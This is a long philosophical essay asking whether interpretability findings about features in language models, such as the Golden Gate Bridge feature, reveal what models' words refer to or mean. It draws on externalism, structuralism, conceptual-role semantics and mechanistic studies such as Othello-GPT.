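One objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched hundreds of moves ahead and the first came out better. In some sense the program knows which move is stronger, but no component contains the reason. Not all knowledge can be stored like sentences on a page, because something inside the system would have to read the page, and its understanding would also need explaining. Similarly, saying that a language model has a feature for Arabic only begins to explain how the model recognises Arabic. The feature might depend on the alphabet alone, or on a great deal of grammar, and researchers would give it the same label in either case.

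This suggests that researchers should find out what a feature does before they decide what it means. Anthropic concedes something close to this in its announcement, which notes that after finding the features, researchers still have to find the circuits that use them. None of this is a reason to doubt that the bridge feature exists.

### What an intervention adds

The strongest objection to the comparison with IQ is that Spearman could not increase g in a schoolchild and observe the effects, whereas Anthropic's researchers could do this with the bridge feature. In the announcement, they claim that the effects of changing a feature show that it shapes what the model does, as well as correlating with certain texts.

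The intervention was a good test of the labels because it used a new kind of evidence. Templeton and colleagues derived the labels purely from the texts that activate each feature, then intervened on prompts where the feature was inactive. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge direction could have produced gibberish or text on an unrelated subject, but the model wrote about the bridge. The essay in The Ideas Letter that describes this result gives no good explanation of why a mere statistical artefact would have this effect.

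Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe detected a property in the activations with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that patching can produce its effect by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. It also cites cases where methods for testing causal explanations gave positive results on random networks. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it can also give false positives.

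Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions to sort out what each kind of evidence supports. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, researchers may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the intervention works under the conditions they tested. They may not yet say that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that it will withstand new attempts to bypass it. The third and hardest question is what the model would have done on one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues think that neither a label's score nor an intervention can determine a feature's meaning precisely without evidence that answers this third question.

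What researchers can discover also depends on the variation in their data. If positive reviews are always about one topic and negative ones about another, researchers can't tell from those data whether a feature stands for the sentiment or the topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised, and the difference shows only when someone brings a magnet near. They also allow that a feature may correspond to something people have no word for, in which case researchers would have to coin one.

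More interventions would help with problems like these, but probably no number of them would settle what a feature is about. The same problem arises with a fire alarm. Smoke sets it off, and people leave the building when it rings. Someone who knew every causal fact about the wiring could still ask whether the bell means that there is smoke, that there is a fire, or that everyone should get out. To answer, they would look at what the alarm is for and how people treat it, neither of which is in the wiring.

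The bridge feature's label is also ambiguous. It could mean that the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, that the bridge is the topic, or that the model should start talking about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues' tests would have given the same results under any of these readings.

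## Reference: what a model's words are about

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it picks out. Since the 1970s, most philosophers of language have thought that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose a distant planet has an exact duplicate of San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts and photographs from there would activate Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature as strongly as those from Earth. But if Claude's sentences are about any bridge, they are about the one in California. If the philosophers' view is right, and it also applies to language models, we can't tell what a model refers to from its activations alone.

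### The case for externalism

Hilary Putnam's best-known argument is against two assumptions about meaning, which he sets out in *Meaning and reference* (Putnam, 1973). The first is that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the term is true of. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state when they use "water" must be applying it to the same stuff.

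Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where this fails. It is very like Earth, and its people speak English, but the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so an Earth speaker and her twin could have had all the same thoughts about the liquid. Still, her word "water" referred to H2O and her twin's referred to XYZ. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) support this by noting that someone from Earth who knew the facts could truthfully say that Twin Earth has no water, only something very like it. Chemists later discovered that *water* is H2O, so their analysis didn't change the word's meaning. Putnam kept the assumption that meaning determines extension and gave up the other one, concluding that meanings "just ain't in the head".

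What a speaker's word refers to can also depend on other people's knowledge. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", he says something false, so his word "beech" must already refer to beeches. It does because he relies on people who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour and hypothesised that every linguistic community has it.

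Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) extends the argument from words to thoughts. Its central case is a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false belief, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man with the same bodily history, including his internal physical states and the words he hears and says, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to some ailments outside the joints. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does, so he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may be true. His beliefs differ from the first man's, though their internal physical states are the same.

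Saul Kripke gave the standard account of how names refer. Someone gives a person a name, others learn it from them, and the chain continues to people who know almost nothing about the person named. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which states that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better. But when Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because his use of the name traces back to Peano.

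Kripke added a condition that matters a lot for language models. In a passage quoted in *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025), he requires anyone who receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not continuing the chain of reference.

Few views in philosophy are as widely accepted as externalism. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). Some philosophers still dissent, especially from Burge's extension of externalism to thoughts. McKinsey, for example, argues that the arthritis case poses no serious problem for the view that a person's mental states depend only on the person.

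### Two models with the same weights

A well-known flaw in Putnam's thought experiment is that the twins can't be exact physical duplicates, because human bodies contain a lot of water. A neural network contains no water, so it is a better subject for the experiment than a person.

Imagine that engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth each train a language model. They use the same architecture, the same random starting values, and training texts that match character for character. The argument then goes as follows:

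1. The two models end up with the same parameters.
2. So on any prompt they compute the same activations, and every feature, circuit and intervention result in one has an exact match in the other.
3. When the Earth model outputs "water", the word refers to H2O, and when the Twin Earth model outputs it, the word refers to XYZ.
4. So the facts inside a network don't determine what its words refer to.

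The first premise needs some care, because the training texts must be identical. A single chemistry textbook from Twin Earth would contain "XYZ" where ours has "H2O", and the parameters would come out slightly different. Putnam avoided this problem by setting his story in 1750, and the engineers can avoid it by training only on texts that old. Alternatively, the chemists of Twin Earth could write the string "H2O" for their own compound, but then "hydrogen" and "oxygen" would have to refer to different things there too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an extreme version of this, a language with the syntax of English and a wildly different interpretation, and say that a model trained on it would plausibly learn exactly the same weights. (Relabelling a whole language raises a separate problem for theories on which a word's meaning is its relations to other words.)

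Most of the controversy is about the third premise. It assumes that the models' words refer to something and that what they refer to depends on where the training texts came from. Anyone who thinks that models' words refer to nothing will reject it, since the two models would then not differ in what their words refer to. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that if a model's words refer to something, facts about its parameters and activations don't settle what that is.

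In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, Egan says that states of one type supervene on states of another, roughly, if the first can't differ without a corresponding difference in the second. Here the referents differ without any difference in the networks, so reference doesn't supervene on the internal facts. This refutes the constitutive claim as applied to reference, because what a model's words refer to can't consist wholly in facts inside it.

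The evidential and causal claims also hold here. A researcher on each planet could find the same feature and correctly label it "water" in their own language, though each would be relying on knowledge of where the model came from.

Adding the training data to the mechanism would not avoid the conclusion. It would make the mechanism wide, meaning that some of its parts are outside the network, but the data in this case are the same strings on both planets. The mechanism would also have to include the people who wrote the strings and the liquid they drank.

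### Whether a model belongs to a linguistic community

The truth of the third premise depends on whether models' words refer at all. A common reason to doubt that they do is that a model trained on text alone has only processed strings. It has never tasted an apple and couldn't sort apples from oranges, so it is hard to see how its word "apple" could be about apples.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this objection relies on the picture of reference that Kripke and Putnam refuted. Luke has never met Peano either, but his word "Peano" may refer because he learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If so, a model trained on that community's text might inherit the reference in the same way. The text is more than a sequence of shapes because people wrote it and used it to refer, whereas if ants happened to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, their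 trail would refer to nobody.

Their other example is Izzy, a person who is kept from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that he can refer to Peano, even though he has no contact with the world beyond the text. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but because Izzy has a mind, it leaves open whether a mind is necessary.

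On this view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen think it appears to, because chatbots converse in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They also consider whether a speaker must intend to refer. If this means that Luke must intend to refer to whoever best fits his beliefs, it is false, since he refers to someone else even though Gödel fits them better. If it means only that he must implicitly intend to use the word as his community does, it is plausible, and they leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer successfully without a clear idea of a speech community.

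Ostertag thinks a word's history is not enough to fix its reference, contrary to this account. An explanation of why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen has to cite something true of H2O and false of oxygen. But wherever people encountered H2O in the history of the word, they also encountered oxygen, because H2O contains it. Appealing to experts doesn't easily solve this problem, because chemists use "water" differently from one task to another. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a substance that would ruin an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag concludes that models' words may refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

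This is a good objection to the view that history alone fixes reference, but the view has a fairly natural repair. People drink water and breathe oxygen, so they use the two words differently. Text records this difference, and a model's features could reflect it. The way a model uses "water" might then rule out oxygen, while history determines whether the word refers to H2O or XYZ. If so, facts inside the network would help fix reference, though they would still not distinguish the twins.

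### What makes a number a credit score

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) offers a view that depends less on communities. In its main example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what the number means, and the bank tells her that it represents her creditworthiness. She then asks what *makes* it mean that.

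The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. She can watch the calculation run from a list of about 100,000 integers to the final number, but she learns nothing about why the number is an assessment of her credit. The training history is more helpful. The programmers took millions of old cases scored by human assessors and adjusted the network until its outputs came close to those scores. The same initial program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films if they had used other training data.

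Lucie also asks which facts about her led to the score, and the bank tells her that the output of a single neuron means nothing by itself. The story is a little dated here, because interpretability researchers today would look for features instead. They might find one for late payments and show that turning it down raises her score. That would answer her question about causes, but it wouldn't explain why 550 is a credit score rather than, say, a prediction of her income. Cappelen and Dever think the inside of the network is the wrong place to look for that explanation.

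They adapt Kripke's account by removing what they regard as its bias towards human beings. On their proposal, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. No intention is necessary. (Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also look to learning history, but for what it selects internal states to do.)

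Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, whereas a model has one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of that vector, then a model that tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. But as with the two kinds of bat, the activations in later layers can differ between the boxer and the customer, and Cappelen and Dever could trace each set of activations to its own source. A stronger objection is that everything has causes, but most effects don't represent their causes, so some further condition has to distinguish the ones that do.

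### The intentions a model may lack

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism and still hold that models' outputs are meaningless. They agree that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him, but they think he succeeds because he has an implicit intention to do so. He acquires a concept of Peano by reading the name, and this concept explains why he later says "Peano". If he named a pet aardvark "Peano", he would need another concept, and his remarks about the aardvark would come from that one. An implicit intention of this kind is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says, and it doesn't have to be conscious or expressible in words.

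A language model, they argue, has no such connection. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens, and the same kind of network can learn from images or protein sequences without registering what kind of data it is processing. They contrast it with a New Yorker giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She thinks of the neighbourhood, remembers that the F train goes to a station near the university, and says so because she believes it. On their account, a model answers the same question only by calculating which tokens are likely to follow. They call the meaning readers find in its output "ersatz meaning". Readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker of English wrote the text.

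The premise that reference requires some intention is respectable, since Kripke himself held it for names, but the claim that models have no such intention is much less secure. That claim is about what happens inside a network, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye base it on how training and tokenisation work, not on studies of activations. A model trained to predict tokens could do so in many ways. If researchers found that a model answers the subway question using one feature for Jackson Heights and another for the F train, and that altering either one changes the route it recommends, the model would have something quite like the New Yorker's chain of thought.

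Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these features represent only words. But by their own definition of an intention, experiments on a model's internals would be relevant to whether its words refer. The twin models show that such experiments can't determine *what* the words refer to, which is a separate question.

### Names that a model invents

Perhaps a model's words can refer without the model intending anything, just as the words on a photocopy can. Suppose a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The copies still refer to Shakespeare. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls this derivative reference, whereas basic reference requires a producer with beliefs, desires and intentions, such as the biographer.

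The obvious difficulty is that language models mostly write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that draws single words at random from a body of text. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would inherit a meaning from its source, but the sentence as a whole would have none. A language model is different because its output is intelligible only because its training text is. A model trained on gibberish would output gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence is enough for new sentences, including false ones, to inherit meaning.

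Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models depend on intelligibility in this way. If the training text belonged to their reinterpreted version of English, the weights would be the same, so they conclude that a model is sensitive only to statistical properties that go along with intelligibility. This objection seems to fail, because text in the reinterpreted language is intelligible to its speakers. The example changes what the text means, not whether it makes sense. The same reasoning would also imply that photocopies are meaningless, since a photocopier makes the same marks whichever language the page is in, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better objection is that a copier preserves the text it is given, whereas a model takes text apart and recombines it.

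Lederman and Mahowald themselves worry about names that aren't in the training data. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre and plausibly never appears in the training data as a name for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. They propose a harder test in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts, and describes it. The things named wouldn't have existed before the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald assume models can do this and don't report a systematic test.

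Human intentions might enter somewhere else, and they consider four places:

- Human feedback in training could supply them, but models without this training would probably do the task well enough too.
- The model's creators might intend its words to have their usual meanings. But if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's output meant anything.
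- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. Yet if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader's understanding might be what counts. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind draws in sand means nothing, since readers understand that equally well.

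They think the simplest explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have intentions. People who reject interpretationism can ignore this argument.

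Mechanistic evidence would also be particularly helpful when the model uses an invented name. Suppose the activations that normally accompany "Robespierre" are present when the model writes about Marion Starlight, and patching in those for Danton makes it describe Danton while still using the name Marion Starlight. That would be good evidence that the model was originally describing Robespierre. But the evidence would only link one name to another. Whether the activations concern Robespierre or his counterpart in a duplicate French Revolution would still depend on the history of the name "Robespierre".

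### The internalist rejoinder

Some linguists reject the whole externalist approach. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that "Peano" and "water" are unusually favourable examples. Words like "democracy" and "love" don't clearly trace back to any object. Words such as "here" and "us" need a speaker with a location and companions, and a language model has neither in the ordinary sense. Even the histories are doubtful for models, because their tokens don't always match the linguistic units that have histories. For example, one OpenAI tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

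Baggio and Murphy also think that externalists misunderstand reference. In their view, people, rather than words, refer. How someone's words refer depends on concepts and other structures in the mind, and people can communicate because these structures overlap enough between them. They say that facts about the mind and brain explain what determines a word's reference, though not which thing it refers to.

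Baggio and Murphy deny that models have the structures that connect language to the world in people, so this view may not suit interpretability researchers, even though it locates so much of meaning inside the speaker. They treat the denial as fairly obvious from linguistics and psycholinguistics, and offer no experiments on models' internals. Their restriction on the scope of externalism is more convincing. An argument that works for "water" may not work for "here", and the third premise about the twin models concerns only words like "water".

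Another of their examples is a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think such a model would clearly have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. Externalists can agree, and even welcome the example. If the trails spelled the same strings as Wikipedia, a model trained on them could have the same weights as one trained on Wikipedia, but only the Wikipedia model's words would have a history of reference.

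Baggio and Murphy want to allow that a model's claims can be false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, people need to be able to correct it. They propose that the text can be *about* Peano, in that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it, even though the model doesn't refer to him. This is probably enough for checking facts, but it makes the text's subject matter depend on human language, which is outside the network.

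### Whether narrow content is enough

Defenders of internal explanation can accept everything about the twin models and deny that it matters. Such twins share what some philosophers call narrow content, usually defined as a rule that gives a referent for each setting in which the speaker might have learned the word. For "water", the rule gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The word's actual referent is its wide content.

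The case for relying on narrow content is that an explanation of behaviour has to cite its causes, and the immediate causes of a model's output are the prompt and the parameters. The two models share both, so they produce the same text whether "water" refers to H2O or XYZ. If researchers only want to know why a prompt led to an answer, they can ignore reference. They can still use circuits and interventions, and feature labels keep much of their value.

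An explanation of this kind can't account for why an answer was right. Suppose both models output "Water contains hydrogen." The sentence is true on Earth but false on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ and contains no hydrogen. The mechanistic explanation would be the same in both cases, so it would leave out what makes one model right and the other wrong. Similarly, if each model ordered water, a full account of its activations would explain the text of the order but not which liquid arrived.

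It is also debatable whether narrow content is content at all. The rule for "water" gives a referent only once somebody specifies the setting, so on its own it isn't about anything. Narrow content also includes less as the twins become less alike. Models trained on text from H2O and XYZ speakers could share the idea of a clear liquid that people drink, but a model trained on the reinterpreted version of English need not share even that idea, although its weights are the same.

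Putnam was sceptical that psychology could do without wide states. He pointed out that being jealous of someone isn't narrow, because in the ordinary sense it requires that the other person exists. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, Burge holds that meanings are in the head, but that external reality partly determines which meanings they are. Similarly, a footprint is entirely in the sand, but it is a footprint only because a foot made it. On this view, researchers who find a feature for water have found the right thing inside the network, but they can't classify it correctly by looking only there.

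### The same argument applied to brains

The other reply is that none of this is specific to neural networks, since Putnam and Burge were writing about people. The man with the sore thigh has the same internal physical history in both communities, so a complete description of his brain wouldn't show whether he believes that he has *arthritis*. We don't conclude from this that neuroscience has failed or that the man's words are meaningless. Likewise, the fact that a network's parameters don't determine what "water" refers to is no sign of a defect in the network or in the methods for studying it.

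This is correct, and it means that researchers can't conclude that a model's words lack reference just because they find none inside the model. They would find none inside a person's brain either. Better tools would not solve the problem, since even perfect knowledge of every activation would leave the twins indistinguishable.

But anyone who replies that brains don't fix reference either accepts the conclusion about reference and extends it to everyone. They also accept it for beliefs, which is awkward for proposals such as David Chalmers's that interpretability should aim to find a model's propositional attitudes. That people's words refer isn't in doubt, so for people the only question is what the words refer to. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute that models' words refer at all, and the comparison with brains doesn't answer them.

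Burge's patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, which suggests that he meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it. Chatbots also accept corrections, sometimes even false ones. It is hard to tell from the conversation whether a model that does so is deferring to experts or just producing a likely reply to a complaint. Researchers could compare how a model processes a correction from a doctor with how it processes the same words from someone with no expertise. A difference that affected the model's later use of the term would be some evidence of deference.

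## Meaning as a word's relations to other words

A theory of meaning based on reference has to include things outside the network, as the twin models show. Some linguists and philosophers hold instead that a word's meaning is its place among other words. "Tuesday" means what it does because Tuesday comes after Monday and before Wednesday and is one of seven days. Language models learn a huge number of relations like these. If meaning consists in such relations, a model's meanings could be inside it, so the constitutive claim is most likely to be true on this view.

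### From Saussure to word vectors

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose early twentieth-century lectures founded structuralism, held that a language is a system of signs and that each sign gets its value from its differences from the others. For example, the French "mouton" and the English "sheep" differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat.

In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris turned a related idea, the distributional hypothesis, into a method. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal Critical AI, describes the hypothesis as the idea that we can infer what a word means from the statistics of the words around it, without looking at definitions or at the things it refers to. Harris claimed that a distributional description of language "is complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning".

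The essay illustrates this with a window of two words on each side. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs", the neighbours of "fox" are "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over". Repeating this across a large collection of text gives a table of which words occur together, perhaps covering 200,000 distinct words. An algorithm then compresses the table into a list of about 200 numbers for each word, called its embedding. Words that appear near similar words get similar embeddings. In one published set, the closest words to "queen" include "princess", "king" and "coronation". Arithmetic on embeddings also works to some extent. For example, king − man + woman gives a point close to queen.

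The individual numbers in a word's vector don't matter. Two networks that start from different random values and train on the same text tend to give each word a different vector, but the differences between words' vectors are much the same in both networks. For this reason, *Computation and its Connotations*, on the philosophy blog deontologistics, calls the early embedding program word2vec the clearest vindication of Saussure that anyone had produced.

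*What Large Language Models Know* is much more pessimistic, arguing that models state falsehoods because their design excludes reference, and that even their true sentences are true by accident. This goes too far, because people wrote much of the training text about real things, so the relations among words carry a lot of information about the world. A model that relies on those relations to say something true about San Francisco isn't right by accident. But the essay has a point, since a sentence can fit perfectly among other sentences and still be false.

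### From neighbours to inferences

Appearing in similar contexts is also a crude measure of meaning. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close, though the words are opposites. Anyone who understands "hot" knows that a hot thing isn't cold, but a list of the word's nearest neighbours doesn't show that.

Conceptual-role semantics, which the philosopher Ned Block developed in the 1980s, holds that a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. On this view, "bachelor" means what it does because of inferences such as the one from "he is a bachelor" to "he is unmarried". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. They note that people understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine" even though it refers to nothing.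 They also point out that conceptual roles are relations between internal states, so we can't tell from a model's architecture whether it has them. Finding out requires studying those states, which is what interpretability researchers do.

The reviewer at deontologistics defends a version called inferentialism, associated with the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. On this view, a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red!" at red objects doesn't understand "red", because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. A blind biologist who can't recognise a tiger by sight still understands "tiger", provided she knows that tigers are animals. Inferentialists also give perception and action a role. They count looking out of the window and saying "It's raining" as a move into language, and picking up an umbrella on hearing it as a move out, but they think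 inference ties these moves together.

Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) lists several difficulties with applying conceptual roles to models. One is holism. If every relation counts, a model that learns one new fact about bridges slightly changes the meaning of all its words, and no two speakers ever mean quite the same thing. A natural reply is that communication needs only similar roles, but then someone has to say how similar. Block himself wondered whether a conceptual role is content or only helps determine it.

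His original theory required concepts to mediate between sensory inputs and behaviour, and Millière and Buckner say that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. This objection is weaker for a model that accepts photographs and operates software than for one that only exchanges text. The most serious doubt, in their view, is that the correlations a model learns may only simulate inferential roles, without any standard that makes an inference right or wrong.

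### Meaning without concepts in *Language Machines*

In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby, a co-author of the essay that compares feature labels with IQ, makes a bold case for a structuralist reading of language models. He asks for a theory of meaning that leaves out cognition, or at least what people have usually taken for cognition. He opposes what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do. In an interview with Robin Manley, he says critics of language models fall back on this habit when they decide that the essence of language must be the speaker's intent.

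Put together from the book and the interview, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a sign depends on its position in the whole system of signs. Reference is one of the things this system makes possible.
2. The system belongs to a culture, and nobody has access to all of it.
3. Training compresses a large part of the system's written record into a model.
4. A model's text draws on these relations, so it is real language and has meaning.
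5. None of this requires the model to have concepts or intelligence.

This is why Weatherby considers a chatbot's sentence about a bridge meaningful but objects when researchers call a feature its concept of the bridge. He thinks the sentence gets its meaning from the system of signs, and that words and numbers interact "without concepts producing the interaction or the outputs". He compares models with computers, which do computation without understanding it. Henry Farrell's review, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), quotes his suggestion that LLM should stand for "large literary machine", because these systems generate new combinations of words before anyone puts the words to use. According to Weatherby, a model can write poetry but only a person can write a poem, because a poem also needs an intention.

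The fifth step doesn't settle whether models have concepts. If meaning doesn't require concepts, a model could produce meaningful text without any, but it could still have some. Structuralists themselves disagree about whether models do. Weatherby told Manley that Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher who has influenced his work, thinks these systems contain a structured distribution of concepts. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* takes her to mean that models produce meaningful representations through operations much like those of human minds.

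Weatherby also makes claims about what happens inside a model. When he asked one about a colleague's book on the philosopher Theodor Adorno, it kept repeating that mathematics is socially constructed, which isn't the colleague's view. Weatherby guesses that the word "mathematics" changed the pattern of activity in the model, because little has been written about Adorno and mathematics together, and the scholars who write about both often say that mathematics is socially constructed. This is a plausible causal hypothesis about the network, and researchers could test it by finding which features are active and turning some of them down.

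The reviewer at deontologistics likes Weatherby's book but objects that it neglects inference. Weatherby treats a theory based on reference as the main alternative to his own, and the reviewer thinks this is partly because he misreads Gottlob Frege. Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can understand both without knowing this. If meaning is closer to sense than to reference, a theory of meaning can start from whole sentences and their role in reasoning rather than from the things words refer to.

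The same review distinguishes implication from connotation. "That's strange" and "that's queer" can support the same inferences in most contexts, but "queer" has other associations. The reviewer thinks language models learn implications and connotations without separating them, which would explain why they have generally been better at style than at logic. On this account, what models learn is a step toward cognition, and training them to reason may take them further.

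Kirschenbaum (2025), reviewing the book for Critical Inquiry, adds that it doesn't discuss aphasia and seems to assume Indo-European languages, with examples only in English and German. The omission of aphasia matters most here, because some people with severe aphasia lose much of their language and can still reason, which is direct evidence about how separable language and cognition are in people.

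### The connections that researchers have found

There is some evidence that models have machinery for implication, but that association often overrides it. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but that other mechanisms, which respond to the content, can overpower it. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit.

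Beckmann and Queloz borrow Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and argue that models show three tiers of it. They don't offer a theory of word meaning, but their evidence about understanding is also relevant to meaning, since conceptual roles are made of connections too.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different presentations of the same thing. The main evidence offered for it is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Models can also connect different concepts. Once attention heads have brought in information from earlier words, other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons, can link a concept to related ones, such as "cat" to "mammal". A conceptual-role theorist hopes to find links of this kind.

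The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, concerns facts that could have been different. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified picture, a single weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" unit to an "in San Francisco" unit, so activating the first activates the second. Real models spread each concept across many units, but interventions confirm that the multi-layer perceptrons add most of the information about a subject.

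Their other evidence for this tier comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without the board or the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to detect from the network's activations whether the square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. When the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the information the probes had found.

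In principled understanding, the highest tier, a model replaces memorised cases with a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

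By then it was treating numbers as angles on a circle. It gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score that is roughly a total of terms like

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of k. Each term has its greatest value, 1, when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score about 0.998 on our example, nearly as much as 13. With k = 20, 14 would score only about 0.44, but some distant wrong answers would come close to 1. Adding several values of k together leaves 13 clearly ahead.

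The mechanisms in large models are messier. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined one mechanism that estimated the total at around 92 with others that computed its last digits, to get 95. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local rules, some of which apply only near a particular square. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models understand things in an alien way, and argue that simplicity may be a requirement only for minds with limited working memory.

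The Othello network and the adding network were each trained on one narrow task, so they show what training can produce but not how much of a chatbot's vocabulary works this way.

### Matching one geometry to another

If meaning is a matter of relations, two models that mean the same things should have similar internal geometry, even when their vectors have nothing else in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide striking evidence of this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Vectors from different models normally can't be compared, and the obvious way to translate between them is to run the same texts through both models and learn from the paired vectors.

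Jha and colleagues worked without pairs, training a translator to map vectors that different models had produced from different texts into a shared space. The translated vectors had high cosine similarity with the target model's own vectors (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). This worked for models with different architectures, sizes and training data. It also creates a security problem, because someone who steals a database containing only vectors can work out sensitive information about the documents behind them. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same task with linear transformations.

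This result favors structuralism, since it suggests that the parts of a pattern can be identified from their relations alone to a surprising degree. Jha and colleagues connect it with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that different models approach one universal structure. But people wrote the texts in all the training sets, so the models may agree because they all learned how people write. That would fit Weatherby's view better than the view that the models have converged on the world itself.

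Comparing text-only models with something outside text would help to decide between these explanations. Colour suits this because psychologists can ask people how similar two shades look and arrange the shades so that distance represents perceived difference. Researchers can then check whether the colour words in a text-only model have a similar arrangement, with orange between red and yellow, for instance. They can also compare a text model with an image model by checking whether words that are close together in the first correspond to photographs that are close together in the second.

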